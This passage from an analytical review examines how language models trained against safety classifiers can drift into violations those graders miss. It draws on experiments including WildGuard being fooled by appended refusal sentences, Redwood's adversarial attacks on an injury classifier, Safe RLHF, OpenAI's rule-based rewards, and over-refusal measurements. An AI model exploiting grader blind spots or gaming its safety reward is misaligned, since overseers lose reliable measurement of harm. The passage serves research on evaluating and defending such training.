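The benchmarks also gave conflicting results. The generators fulfilled 4.0% and 6.3% of HarmBench's requests, down from 28.7% before training. But on StrongREJECT, another test of harmful requests, their average harmfulness scores rose from 0.018 to 0.046 and 0.031.

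WildGuard's training data is a likely explanation. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in that data. Half were refusals, and every refusal was labeled "unharmful". A classifier trained on this data has no examples of refusals that are still harmful, so it can learn to treat refusal wording as proof of safety.

Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. On average, the added sentence changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful for about a quarter of the responses, compared with about 3% for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Adding unrelated sentences had almost no effect on WildGuard's verdicts.

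Qwen3Guard's lower sensitivity makes its near-total disagreement with gpt-oss harder to explain. Training may have favoured mild violations that several guard classifiers pass, and some of the 310 responses may have received the "controversial" label, which counted as safe. Gpt-oss may also have been too strict. Nobody checked these responses by hand, so the evidence for this form of gaming in training is one significant result from one reference judge, supported by a well-documented weakness in the classifier.

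### Movement into missed violations

Changing the form of the reward can increase missed violations even if the surrogate stays the same. When Lee and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a pass/fail reward, Llama's missed-violation rate, as scored by Qwen3Guard, rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. Both rises were significant. The rate also rose in both runs when scored by gpt-oss, but by less.

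The share of HarmBench's harmful requests that the generators fulfilled fell from 28.7% to 16.3% and 16.7%, so the training would have looked successful on that benchmark alone. But HarmBench uses different prompts and always takes the generator's most likely next token, whereas the missed-violation rate comes from randomly sampled training responses. A generator can therefore improve on HarmBench while its less likely responses get worse.

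The rise may be partly because pass/fail rewards often provide no signal. On Llama, all eight responses received the same reward in 92% of the groups for harmful prompts under pass/fail rewards, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward. Training still penalised refusals on the other 60% of prompts, which may have made the model more willing to answer harmful prompts too, since little discouraged it from doing so. Refusal rates on OR-Bench-Hard fit this explanation, falling from 28.7% to 9.0% and 24.0%, but Lee and colleagues did not test it.

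When pass/fail rewards varied within a group, they varied much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.41 instead of 0.06. This is unlikely to matter much, because the paper's version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

That division also amplifies noise in probability rewards. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) describes a simple precaution, rounding a classifier's score to two decimal places before using it as a reward. Lee and colleagues compared only the two extremes, the full probability and pass/fail. A reward with three or five levels might avoid some of the problems of both.

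The evidence against pass/fail rewards comes mainly from the two Llama runs, because Lee and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on Qwen2.5. When GPT-4o mini supplied pass/fail verdicts, the missed-violation rate rose on Llama and fell on Qwen2.5, but no change was significant. The same was true of the referral reward, which used such verdicts only where Jev was uncertain.

A later breakdown by topic found significant increases only for medical and mental-health prompts. Under the pass/fail reward, the missed-violation rate rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points on these prompts, and by 1.1 and 1.2 on the rest. But health prompts made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts, so roughly two thirds of the overall rise came from other topics. The early window contained fewer than 60 health prompts per run, and gpt-oss did not confirm the health result.

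### The human audit

All these rates depend on the reference judges being right. To check the judges, Lee and colleagues had two people label 200 responses from the last 50 steps of the two Llama runs with weaker optimisation, both of which used the probability reward.

| Group of responses | Labelled | Harmful according to the final human label |
|---|---|---|
| Jev and Qwen3Guard both passed them | 98 | 0.1%, after weighting |
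| Jev confidently passed them, Qwen3Guard flagged them | 60 | 13.3% |
| Jev was uncertain | 40 | 22.5% |
| Jev confidently flagged them | 2 | Not reported |

Only 13.3% of the suspected misses were harmful according to the final label (95% interval: 5.0% to 23.3%). The suspected misses include responses that Qwen3Guard rated controversial, but of the 18 it rated unsafe, 11.1% were harmful. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstate missed harm seven- to ninefold.

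The final labels are uncertain because agreement between the two annotators was low (κ = 0.21) and one designated annotator decided most disagreements. If a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, 33.3% of the suspected misses would have counted as actual misses.

Qwen3Guard also overlooked some harm. People found two harmful responses among those that both judges had passed, or about 0.1% of that group. Qwen3Guard counted roughly 1.1% of responses to harmful prompts as misses, and 11.1% of those were real, which is also about 0.1% of responses to harmful prompts. Based on these tiny counts, a reference judge may overlook about as many real misses as it correctly identifies.

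The audit does not show whether missed harm rose or fell during training, because all the responses came from the end. It also does not cover the pass/fail or WildGuard runs, which provide the main evidence that misses increased.

The results suggest that a stronger judge would not have solved the problem. Ten of the responses that Jev confidently passed were harmful according to the final label. GPT-4o mini, the judge used for referrals, caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one, the same one. Among the responses Jev was uncertain about, GPT-4o mini caught seven of the nine harmful ones but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 25.8% of the harmless ones.

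Lee and colleagues call such misses a blind spot that the judges share. However, the two annotators had not agreed that any of the ten responses was harmful, so the judges may have failed to recognise harm, or they may have used the same threshold for harm as one of the annotators.

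## Training results re-rated by people

People who read the generator's outputs after training can find violations that every automatic judge missed and harmless outputs that every judge flagged. Several earlier studies relied on human ratings much more heavily than Lee and colleagues did, and some used the ratings to retrain the surrogate.

### Toxicity scores close to zero

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used toxicity classifiers to make a language model less toxic, then asked people whether the model had improved. They measured toxicity automatically with Perspective API, a widely used commercial classifier from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It estimates the probability that readers would find a text toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that someone might leave the discussion.

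The generator had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on web text. Welbl and colleagues tried three ways of making it less toxic, alone and in combination. They removed documents with high Perspective scores before training, and the strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of them. They also filtered outputs by sampling up to four continuations of a prompt and returning the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third method steered the model's hidden state with PPLM. All three methods favour text that a classifier scores as harmless, though none is reinforcement learning.

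The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations received a Perspective score above 0.5.

| | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Strictest data filter | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Data filter and output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Forty-nine annotators rated 300 continuations per setting, with at least three ratings for each continuation. Because high toxicity scores had become so rare, Welbl and colleagues included extra high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. The annotators also found that the optimisation had made the models less toxic, and their average ratings fell largely in parallel with the automatic scores.

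Among continuations that still had a Perspective score above 0.75, people found far fewer toxic texts than the scores implied, and the gap widened as the methods became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these high-scoring texts were false alarms. The combination of all three methods left only three texts in this range, so the evidence for it is thin.

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the scores matched the human ratings within each score range. A rank correlation of 1 means the texts are in the same order by score and by human rating, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means higher scores tended to go with lower human ratings. The filtered model in the table has the strictest data filter and no other intervention.

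| Perspective score | Toxic prompts, unfiltered | Toxic prompts, filtered | Non-toxic prompts, unfiltered | Non-toxic prompts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.11 | −0.33 |

On toxic prompts, filtering cut the correlation in the top range from 0.65 to 0.13, while agreement at low scores held up or improved. On non-toxic prompts, high scores were uninformative even before filtering. Each figure for the top range is probably based on a few dozen texts at most, so the difference between −0.11 and −0.33 may be chance. Some false alarms are hard to explain, such as the scores of 0.90 for a description of a Belgian-style ale and 0.95 for an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons.

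Optimisation removes true violations more thoroughly than it removes the classifier's mistakes, so false alarms come to make up most of what the classifier flags. Suppose Perspective flags 100 outputs, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless, and a second classifier then filters them. It removes 95% of the toxic ones, since most classifiers detect obvious insults, but only 30% of the harmless ones, since the two classifiers make partly different mistakes. That leaves 4 toxic outputs and 14 harmless ones, so false alarms have risen from 20% to 78% of Perspective's flags. The model is much less toxic than before, but lowering its Perspective score further would mostly remove harmless text.

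Harmless text about minorities is especially likely to disappear. Among the filtered model's continuations with a score above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay", compared with 4.1% for the unfiltered model. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 34% toxic, 32% harmless and 34% unclear.

The filtered model also became worse at predicting text by and about such groups, as measured by the loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the text. Before filtering, the loss was nearly the same for sentences about male and female actors, but afterwards it was higher for women. Of the ethnic groups tested, Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase. Tweets in African-American English already had a higher loss than tweets in white-aligned English, and their loss also rose more. Perspective flagged 27.9% of the African-American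 English tweets and 15.4% of the white-aligned ones, which suggests how the classifier's bias could have reached the model through the training data.

A small increase in loss doesn't prove that a model has kept its coverage. Welbl and colleagues show that an output filter that accepts every text with probability at least $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss per token on a text of $n$ tokens by at most

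$$\frac{-\ln \varepsilon}{n}.$$

If a filter accepted only one in a million texts about women, the model would almost never write about women, but its loss on a 500-token text would rise by at most 0.03.

Lee and colleagues' audit in 2026 found a similar excess of false alarms with much newer judges.

### Sparrow's rule model

Glaese and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the toxicity study, divided the broad idea of harm into specific rules for Sparrow. This made human labels more consistent. When raters judged the same dialogues, their agreement was 0.53 on specific harm rules and 0.37 on harmfulness in general, on a scale like Cohen's κ.

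The rule model estimates the probability that Sparrow broke a given rule anywhere in a dialogue. Its training data came from conversations in which raters tried to make Sparrow break one rule. This targeting produced violations that the raters rarely thought of otherwise, such as financial advice. In a small comparison on 538 dialogues, with 30% kept for testing, the rule model detected whether any rule had been broken with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for a general safety classifier. Unlike the rule model, the general classifier used a classification head, so the specific rules may not account for the whole difference.

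The rule model affected Sparrow's behaviour twice. In reinforcement learning, the reward was the sum of a helpfulness score and the average rule score, each normalised to a similar scale, plus small rewards for valid and concise answers. After training, Sparrow could also generate eight candidate responses and return the one with the highest value of

$$R = \frac{e^{h}}{e^{h} + e^{\bar h}}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)\right)^{1/n},$$

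where $h$ is the candidate's helpfulness score, $\bar h$ is the average helpfulness score on a validation set, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the dialogue violates rule $i$.

Averaging over many rules weakens the penalty for breaking one. With 23 rules, a response that certainly follows 22 of them but has a 90% chance of breaking the other has a rule factor of $0.1^{1/23}$, or 0.90. It would score higher than a fully compliant response of average helpfulness if raters preferred it in about 55% of comparisons. Using the lowest rule score instead would prevent this, but a single false alarm could then give a good response a low score.

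People probed Sparrow again after training. With both reinforcement learning and the choice among eight candidates, it broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. Both steps also made raters prefer its answers more often. When Glaese and colleagues trained for helpfulness alone, violations increased. Adding the rule model or adversarial conversations to training reduced violations, and adding both reduced them most.

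The 8% rate comes from conversations in which people were trying to cause violations, so the rate in ordinary use was presumably lower. The person who led each conversation also judged it, and the figure excludes conversations where that person was unsure.

The improvement was uneven, with no decrease in violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. One explanation from Glaese and colleagues is that they collected fewer dialogues on these rules to protect their annotators. They also suggest that web searches supplied convincing support for bad answers, and that the people who rated helpfulness often hadn't seen the rules and may have preferred answers that broke them.

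A rule model that judges one dialogue at a time also can't detect a bias that shows only across many dialogues. Reinforcement learning raised Sparrow's bias score from 0.06 to 0.10 on one test and from 0.05 to 0.10 on the ambiguous questions of another. The scores range from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that a model favours answers that reinforce stereotypes. As with the filtered models of Welbl and colleagues, violations in individual texts fell while overall bias rose.

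### Redwood's injury classifier

In the Redwood Research project, people, rather than an optimiser, searched for the classifier's errors. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) started with a language model that continued fan fiction by one sentence. Their policy's only rule was that the new sentence must not introduce an injury to any character. A classifier with 304 million parameters scored each proposed sentence, and the system discarded those that scored above a threshold. The generator was never trained against the classifier.

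The initial training set contained 166,210 labelled story excerpts with their continuations, 10% of them injurious. Ziegler and colleagues then collected new examples in three rounds and retrained the classifier after each:

| Round | How the examples arose | Training examples | Injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier scored below 0.05 | 1,492 | 46% |
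| Paraphrases | GPT-3 reworded the manual examples, and the team kept versions that the classifier passed | 12,514 | 21% |
| Tool-assisted | Contractors used an editor that suggested words that would lower the score | 4,904 | 62% |

The editor also used the classifier's gradient to highlight the words that most affected the score. This gave people some of the information that a gradient-based training method would use. For the comparison between rounds, Ziegler and colleagues removed one original example for each new one they added, so that every classifier was trained on the same number of examples.

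On ordinary outputs, the additional labelling made no measurable difference. People labelled 100,033 randomly chosen continuations and found 2,447 injurious ones. The original classifier missed two of these, and the later versions missed three, two and two. Two misses out of 2,447 is 0.08%, but the true rate could be between about 0.01% and 0.3%. Improvement is hard to demonstrate when a classifier already misses so little, because basing the estimate on 20 misses would require about a million labelled continuations.

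The missed share was so low because the threshold was strict, at a predicted probability of about 0.2%. All four versions wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless continuations. Raters still judged the filtered stories practically as good as the unfiltered ones, because a story can continue in many ways. A 25% false-alarm rate would do much more damage in training an assistant, since a question may have only one useful answer.

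The additional labels made the classifier harder to attack. The average time a contractor needed to find an example it missed rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the editor and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The later classifiers also missed fewer of the examples that had fooled earlier ones. But most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled its predecessors, which suggests that retraining left old errors in place more often than it created new ones.

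The remaining errors seemed less serious, at least among those the contractors found. The worst of ten examples that the original classifier missed implied that a character had lost his only hand, while the worst of ten that the final version missed only implied that a character's father had died at some earlier point. But the contractors tended to submit borderline cases, and Ziegler and colleagues constructed examples with more blatant injuries when they used the editor themselves.

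After publication, a Redwood researcher took about 40 minutes to write a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury. Redwood's team concluded that the project had fallen well short of its aim. They suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, which would make it look more robust than it was. They had also updated it only once during the tool-assisted round, so contractors could reuse tactics that worked.

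### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined repeated relabelling with reinforcement learning. They began with Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter generator that often answered harmful requests. In each of three rounds, they sampled responses from the current generator, had crowdworkers label them, fitted new models of helpfulness and harm, and trained the generator again. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to make the latest generator fail.

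Crowdworkers marked a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The violation surrogate, which Dai and colleagues call the cost model, learned from both the labels and the rankings. Let $C(x)$ be its score for response $x$, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $s$ the safety label, equal to 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. If raters considered $x_1$ more harmful than $x_2$, the loss for the pair is

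$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x_1)-C(x_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1C(x_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2C(x_2)\big).$$

The terms with safety labels are ordinary cross-entropy with logit $C$, so $\sigma(C)$ can be read as a predicted violation probability. The comparison term trains the model to rank two responses to the same prompt, even when both are harmful or both are safe. This helps reinforcement learning, which depends on differences between such responses.

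Dai and colleagues also trained a generator on the logits of a plain safety classifier, which they present as Sparrow's approach. According to GPT-4, this improved harmlessness much less than training with a model that had learned from both rankings and labels. The result supports adding rankings to the labels, but it doesn't test Sparrow as a whole, because Sparrow used probabilities for separate rules and continually collected new dialogues.

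The share of responses to the evaluation prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the original generator to 2.45% after the third round. Crowdworkers also preferred the final generator's responses for helpfulness, so it hadn't become safe merely by refusing everything. GPT-4's comparisons also favored the final generator on both safety and helpfulness.

These ratings are stronger evidence than a falling cost score because they would reveal violations that the cost model missed. However, they are not fully independent of the cost model, because the raters apparently came from the same workforce that labelled its training data and would have followed the same definition of harm. If that workforce consistently overlooked some kind of harm, the cost model would learn to overlook it too, and the final ratings would not reveal it.

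The cost model's accuracy did not improve with relabelling. It classified 95.6% of test responses correctly in the first round, 84.5% in the second and 85.9% in the third. Its accuracy at ranking pairs stayed between 74% and 76%. The test data changed along with the generator and the prompts, so the drop doesn't mean that the later cost models were worse. Once the generator no longer gave blatantly harmful answers to simple requests, its responses were probably harder to classify.

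The training constraint on the cost score also allows many violations, so it did not guarantee the low rate that people measured. Dai and colleagues required the average of $C$ to be at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the later ones. A single response with $C = -3$ has a predicted violation probability of about 5%. But the average is also −3 if 80% of responses score −5 and 20% score 5, and the model then rates one response in five as almost certainly harmful.

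A later paper, *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, criticises the cost model for false alarms. It gives examples of safe responses that the cost model scored 0.80 and 0.70, both on the unsafe side, and that a classifier trained only on safety labels scored 0.05 and 0.35. The paper attributes the false alarms to the pairwise comparisons, which require one of two harmless responses to receive a higher cost than the other. However, scores of −1 and −4 would meet that requirement and still mark both responses as safe, so the examples show that false alarms occur without showing that the comparisons cause them.

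Human re-rating also isn't standard practice in this line of work. *BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier paper that introduced the labelling scheme, reports the result of safety training as a fall in the scores from a fixed cost model. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) both trains and evaluates generators with the cost model that Dai and colleagues released.

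### Whether relabelling keeps a surrogate accurate

| Study | Source of new labels | Human-rated outcome | Evidence on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welbl and colleagues | None for retraining | Toxicity fell | High scores became mostly false alarms |
| Glaese and colleagues | Repeated probing of improved agents | Violations in 8% of adversarial conversations | Little improvement on several rules with less data |
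| Ziegler and colleagues | Three rounds of attacks on the classifier | No measurable change on ordinary outputs | Attacks took twice as long |
| Dai and colleagues | Three rounds of responses from the current generator | Harmful responses fell from 53% to 2.5% | Accuracy fell after the first round, then levelled off |

A direct test would have people label outputs from the newly trained generator, then compare the old and retrained surrogates on those outputs. The accuracies Dai and colleagues report don't provide this comparison, because each comes from a different model on different data. They also had no control group that went through three rounds of training without new labels, so the additional training and the new prompts could explain part of the fall in harmful responses.

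Ziegler and colleagues came closest to the direct test by running every classifier on every set of attacks. Retraining fixed many of the errors people had found and some similar ones, but contractors could still find others. But these attacks came from people, and a generator in training might find different errors.

The evidence therefore supports relabelling as a way to repair a surrogate, but not the assumption that the surrogate's accuracy returns to its original level each time, which is roughly the assumption behind Gao and colleagues' formula. The drop from 95.6% to 84.5% in Safe RLHF suggests that later rounds can be harder.

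Relabelling also takes more labels as it succeeds, because violations become rarer. On the Safe RLHF evaluation prompts, about 530 of every 1,000 responses from the original generator would be harmful, compared with about 25 from the final generator. Finding the same number of violations would therefore take roughly 22 times as many labels. Adversarial prompts reduce the number needed, and both Sparrow's developers and Dai and colleagues used them. But a surrogate retrained mainly on attacks may get better at recognising attacks without missing fewer violations in ordinary use, as Redwood's results illustrate.

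The new labels may also be less reliable than the old ones. Once the obvious violations are gone, people judge more borderline cases. They often disagree on these, as Lee and colleagues' annotators did. A surrogate retrained on one annotator's labels for such cases would learn that person's interpretation of the policy, and this would look like an improvement if the same annotator did the testing.

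## What developers report about their own training

A few companies own the largest language models and produce most of the evidence on how these models behave when graders supply safety rewards. Lee and colleagues' generators were small by comparison. OpenAI's experiments include a generator similar in size to GPT-4 and a comparison of GPT-5 with an earlier product. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose which results to publish, and did not release the generators or most of the prompts, so outsiders who examine its arguments can seldom repeat its measurements.

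### A policy as yes/no questions

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models answer narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they rate a whole response against a long policy. They therefore split their policy into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about a response. Sparrow's developers had also broken harm down into specific rules, but they relied on people to label violations.

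Which propositions should be true depends on the request. The policy assigns each request one of three response types:

| Response type | Example of a request | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Write malware | A brief apology and a statement that the model can't help |
| Soft refusal | Describe methods of self-harm | An apology that acknowledges the user's feelings, and gentle encouragement to seek help |
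| Comply | Classify a hateful text | A full answer |

Only one of the 21 propositions, that the response contains disallowed content, is strictly a surrogate for a policy violation. Most of the others concern style and helpfulness, so the reward trains the model to refuse in a particular way as well as to avoid violations.

The grader is a language model trained only to be helpful, which labelled disallowed content with higher precision. The probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" give an estimate $\phi_i(x)$ of the probability that proposition $i$ is true of response $x$. Mu and colleagues also combine the propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed, by multiplying the relevant probabilities and rescaling the results. Each response gets 18 to 23 such numbers, depending on the response type.

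An automatic labeller chooses the response type from the prompt alone, which is a separate source of error. Human labels differed for 15% of the prompts it marked "comply" and 10% of those it marked for a hard refusal. If the human labels are right, even a perfect grader would reward the wrong behaviour on those prompts.

### Fitting the weights

The total reward adds a weighted sum of these numbers to the score $R_{\text{rm}}$ from a helpfulness model:

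$$R(x) = R_{\text{rm}}(x) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one response with the disallowed content. The fitting procedure then minimises the average of

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x_b) - R(x_a)\big)$$

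over all pairs in which $x_a$ should rank above $x_b$. The loss for a pair reaches zero once the better response leads by one point.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives instructions for a bomb a score of 2.0 and a refusal 0.5. For simplicity, the only proposition here is the one on disallowed content, with a probability of 0.95 for the instructions and 0.02 for the refusal. A weight of about −2.7 puts the refusal one point ahead, and a larger penalty would not reduce the loss further. This fitted weight replaces the hand-chosen weight λ of a simple penalty. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, the generator generally refused more allowed requests, though it was sometimes safer.

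The margin protects only against violations that the grader detects. If the grader gave a disguised version of the instructions a probability of 0.10, their total reward would be 1.73, far above the refusal's 0.45. The fitting data would probably not reveal such cases, because Mu and colleagues used the same graders, along with other filters, to check that each generated response had the intended traits, and replaced those that did not. A response meant to contain a violation would therefore probably be discarded if the graders missed the violation. With the largest grader, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in only 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals and 1.5% for allowed requests, but these comparisons used data filtered in this way.

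### Fewer refusals, more violations

Mu and colleagues compared three generators. The helpful-only baseline had no safety data, the human-feedback baseline added ratings from annotators who knew the policy well, and the third used the rule-based reward. Researchers on the team rated responses without knowing which generator had produced them. Three automatic judges also scored responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

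| In % | Helpful-only | Human feedback | Rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses, rated by researchers | 6.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Refusals of allowed requests, rated by researchers | 1.9 | 15.3 | 3.0 |
| Unsafe on WildChat, according to the propositions | 30.7 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Unsafe on WildChat, according to OpenAI's moderation model | 26.3 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Unsafe on WildChat, according to Llama Guard 2 | 14.3 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

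The rule-based reward avoided most of the over-refusal that came with human feedback, but its generator gave about 4 to 22 times as many unsafe responses on WildChat as the human-feedback generator, depending on the judge. The three generators scored similarly on four general capability tests.

The paper's headline result is an F1 of 97.1% for the rule-based reward, 95.8% for the helpful-only baseline and 91.7% for human feedback. This F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of responses that were not unsafe and the share of allowed requests that the generator did not refuse, so an unnecessary refusal lowers the score about as much as a violation. The helpful-only baseline, which had no safety training, therefore scores higher than the human-feedback generator, even though up to 31% of its WildChat responses were unsafe. A developer who cares more about violations would rank the generators differently.

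Human feedback might also have done better with more balanced data. The first human-feedback generator refused every allowed request in the evaluation. Only a third of the training examples for such requests included a low-rated refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues replaced some responses with refusals and retrained. The 15.3% in the table comes from this corrected version, and some of it may still be due to the dataset's composition.

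The WildChat results allow a rough check for gaming, because the reward came from the propositions, not from Llama Guard 2. For the helpful-only generator, Llama Guard 2 flagged about half as many responses as unsafe as the propositions did, but for the rule-based generator it flagged 1.2 times as many. Gaming could cause that shift, but Llama Guard 2 flagged almost seven times as many for the human-feedback generator, which never trained against the propositions. More likely, true violations disappeared while Llama Guard 2's false alarms remained, as happened with Perspective's scores in the toxicity study. The results show no clear sign of gaming, though all three judges could have missed the same violations.

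### Weak graders and safe generators

Mu and colleagues also tried graders of four sizes. The smallest took about 0.001% as much compute to develop as the largest. From smallest to largest, their average accuracy over all propositions was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%. Mu and colleagues then used each grader to supply the reward for a medium-sized generator. With larger graders, the generator refused fewer allowed requests, while its safety stayed roughly constant. According to Mu and colleagues, a weak grader mainly encourages refusal, and the generator learns to refuse well.

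The weak graders here could be identified from over-refusal but not from the safety rate, so a safe generator is poor evidence of an accurate grader. Some of the safety may also have come from an earlier training stage, in which the generator imitated ideal responses. That stage alone gave a moderate improvement.

High accuracy on disallowed content is also weak evidence. On that proposition, the four graders, from smallest to largest, scored 7.4%, 92.5%, 92.9% and 96.9%. The first two scores add up to 99.9%, and the same two graders' scores add up to within one percentage point of 100% on ten other propositions. This would be expected if the smallest grader nearly always answered "yes" and the next one nearly always answered "no". If so, only about 7% of the test responses contained disallowed content, and a grader could miss every violation and still score about 93%. The largest grader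 was wrong on 3.1% of the responses, but the paper doesn't separate misses from false alarms, so it could have missed anywhere from none of the violations to about four in ten.

A grader that always gives the same answer can still be useful as a reward, because the reward uses its probabilities. It may assign a high probability to "yes" for every response, but a slightly higher one for a violation. With the smallest grader, the total reward misranked 5.2% of comparisons for hard refusals, but 32.7% for allowed requests.

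OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. The announcement gives no separate results for these models, and the content policy in the experiments is a simplified example. OpenAI also warns that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify biases in the grader.

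### From refusals to content

With rule-based rewards, the request first determines whether the model should refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that this makes safety depend too much on wording. In their example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture from a distance when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

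For GPT-5, OpenAI used an approach that judges the content of the response. It also changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match, so that the test is now whether the response would make harmful action materially easier, rather than whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, general information can be acceptable even when detailed instructions are not, unless the user clearly states an intention to cause harm.

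Training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. A reasoning model with access to the policy removes unsafe examples. In reinforcement learning, one reward model then gives each response a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The total reward is

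$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A fully compliant response has $s = 1$, a severe or definite violation has $s = 0$, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. A response can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives. Suppose someone asks a question that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose:

| Response | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety score $s$ | Reward |
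|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General overview with safety advice | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| Full instructions, recognised as a violation | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full instructions, missed by the reward model | 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |

The short, plain refusal that rule-based rewards treated as ideal for some requests now receives very little reward. This removes the easiest way to satisfy a classifier that predicts violations. The accuracy of the safety score also matters more, because a partial answer is safe only if it stops at the right level of detail, whereas a refusal is safe even when the reward model makes errors. Minor violations can be rewarded as well as missed ones. In this example, the slightly too detailed answer receives more reward than the compliant overview whenever the detailed answer's safety score exceeds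 0.67.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with refusal training and the other with safe-completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training. A reasoning model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear, and left safety about the same on harmless and malicious requests. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4. On this scale, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety information 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so much of the rise may only show that the generator learned to produce what was rewarded. The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe responses. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage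 points higher than o3's where intent was unclear and 10 points higher on malicious requests, but this comparison doesn't show that safe-completion training alone caused the difference.

In a more independent test, three to five outside reviewers judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model had written each response.

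| | Refusal training | Safe-completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

These ratings support the claim about helpfulness more strongly than the claim about safety. Yuan and colleagues describe the two models in the controlled experiment as matching on safety. Clearly unsafe ratings still fell by a third in that experiment, and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking.

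The remaining violations also appear to have become milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, an automatic grader rated the harm as moderate or high in 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses and 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. A simple violation rate would not show this change. However, the figures cover only responses that an automatic grader had already classified as unsafe. If that grader misses the severe violations that remain, the true distribution of harm would be worse.

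Other developers may be moving in the same direction. According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a preference for responses that comply with the policy and are more helpful. They say Anthropic balanced these aims implicitly instead of combining separate scores.

### Reasoning graders in deployed products

OpenAI first developed the approach behind gpt-oss-safeguard for an internal grader called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, a generative model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for matching human experts' judgments. Because the grader learns from human labels, it can learn the experts' mistakes along with their reasoning.

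Safety Reasoner is the slower model that reviews what OpenAI's small classifiers select. Sometimes it runs in the background so that users don't have to wait. For images and Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, it checks outputs step by step during generation and can block them. Safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

Violations that the small classifiers miss never reach the slower grader, Safety Reasoner. If the classifiers select 95% of violations and Safety Reasoner recognises 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. A developer who used the same arrangement as a reward would have to give a good score to any content the small classifiers didn't select, so training would favour violations that they miss.

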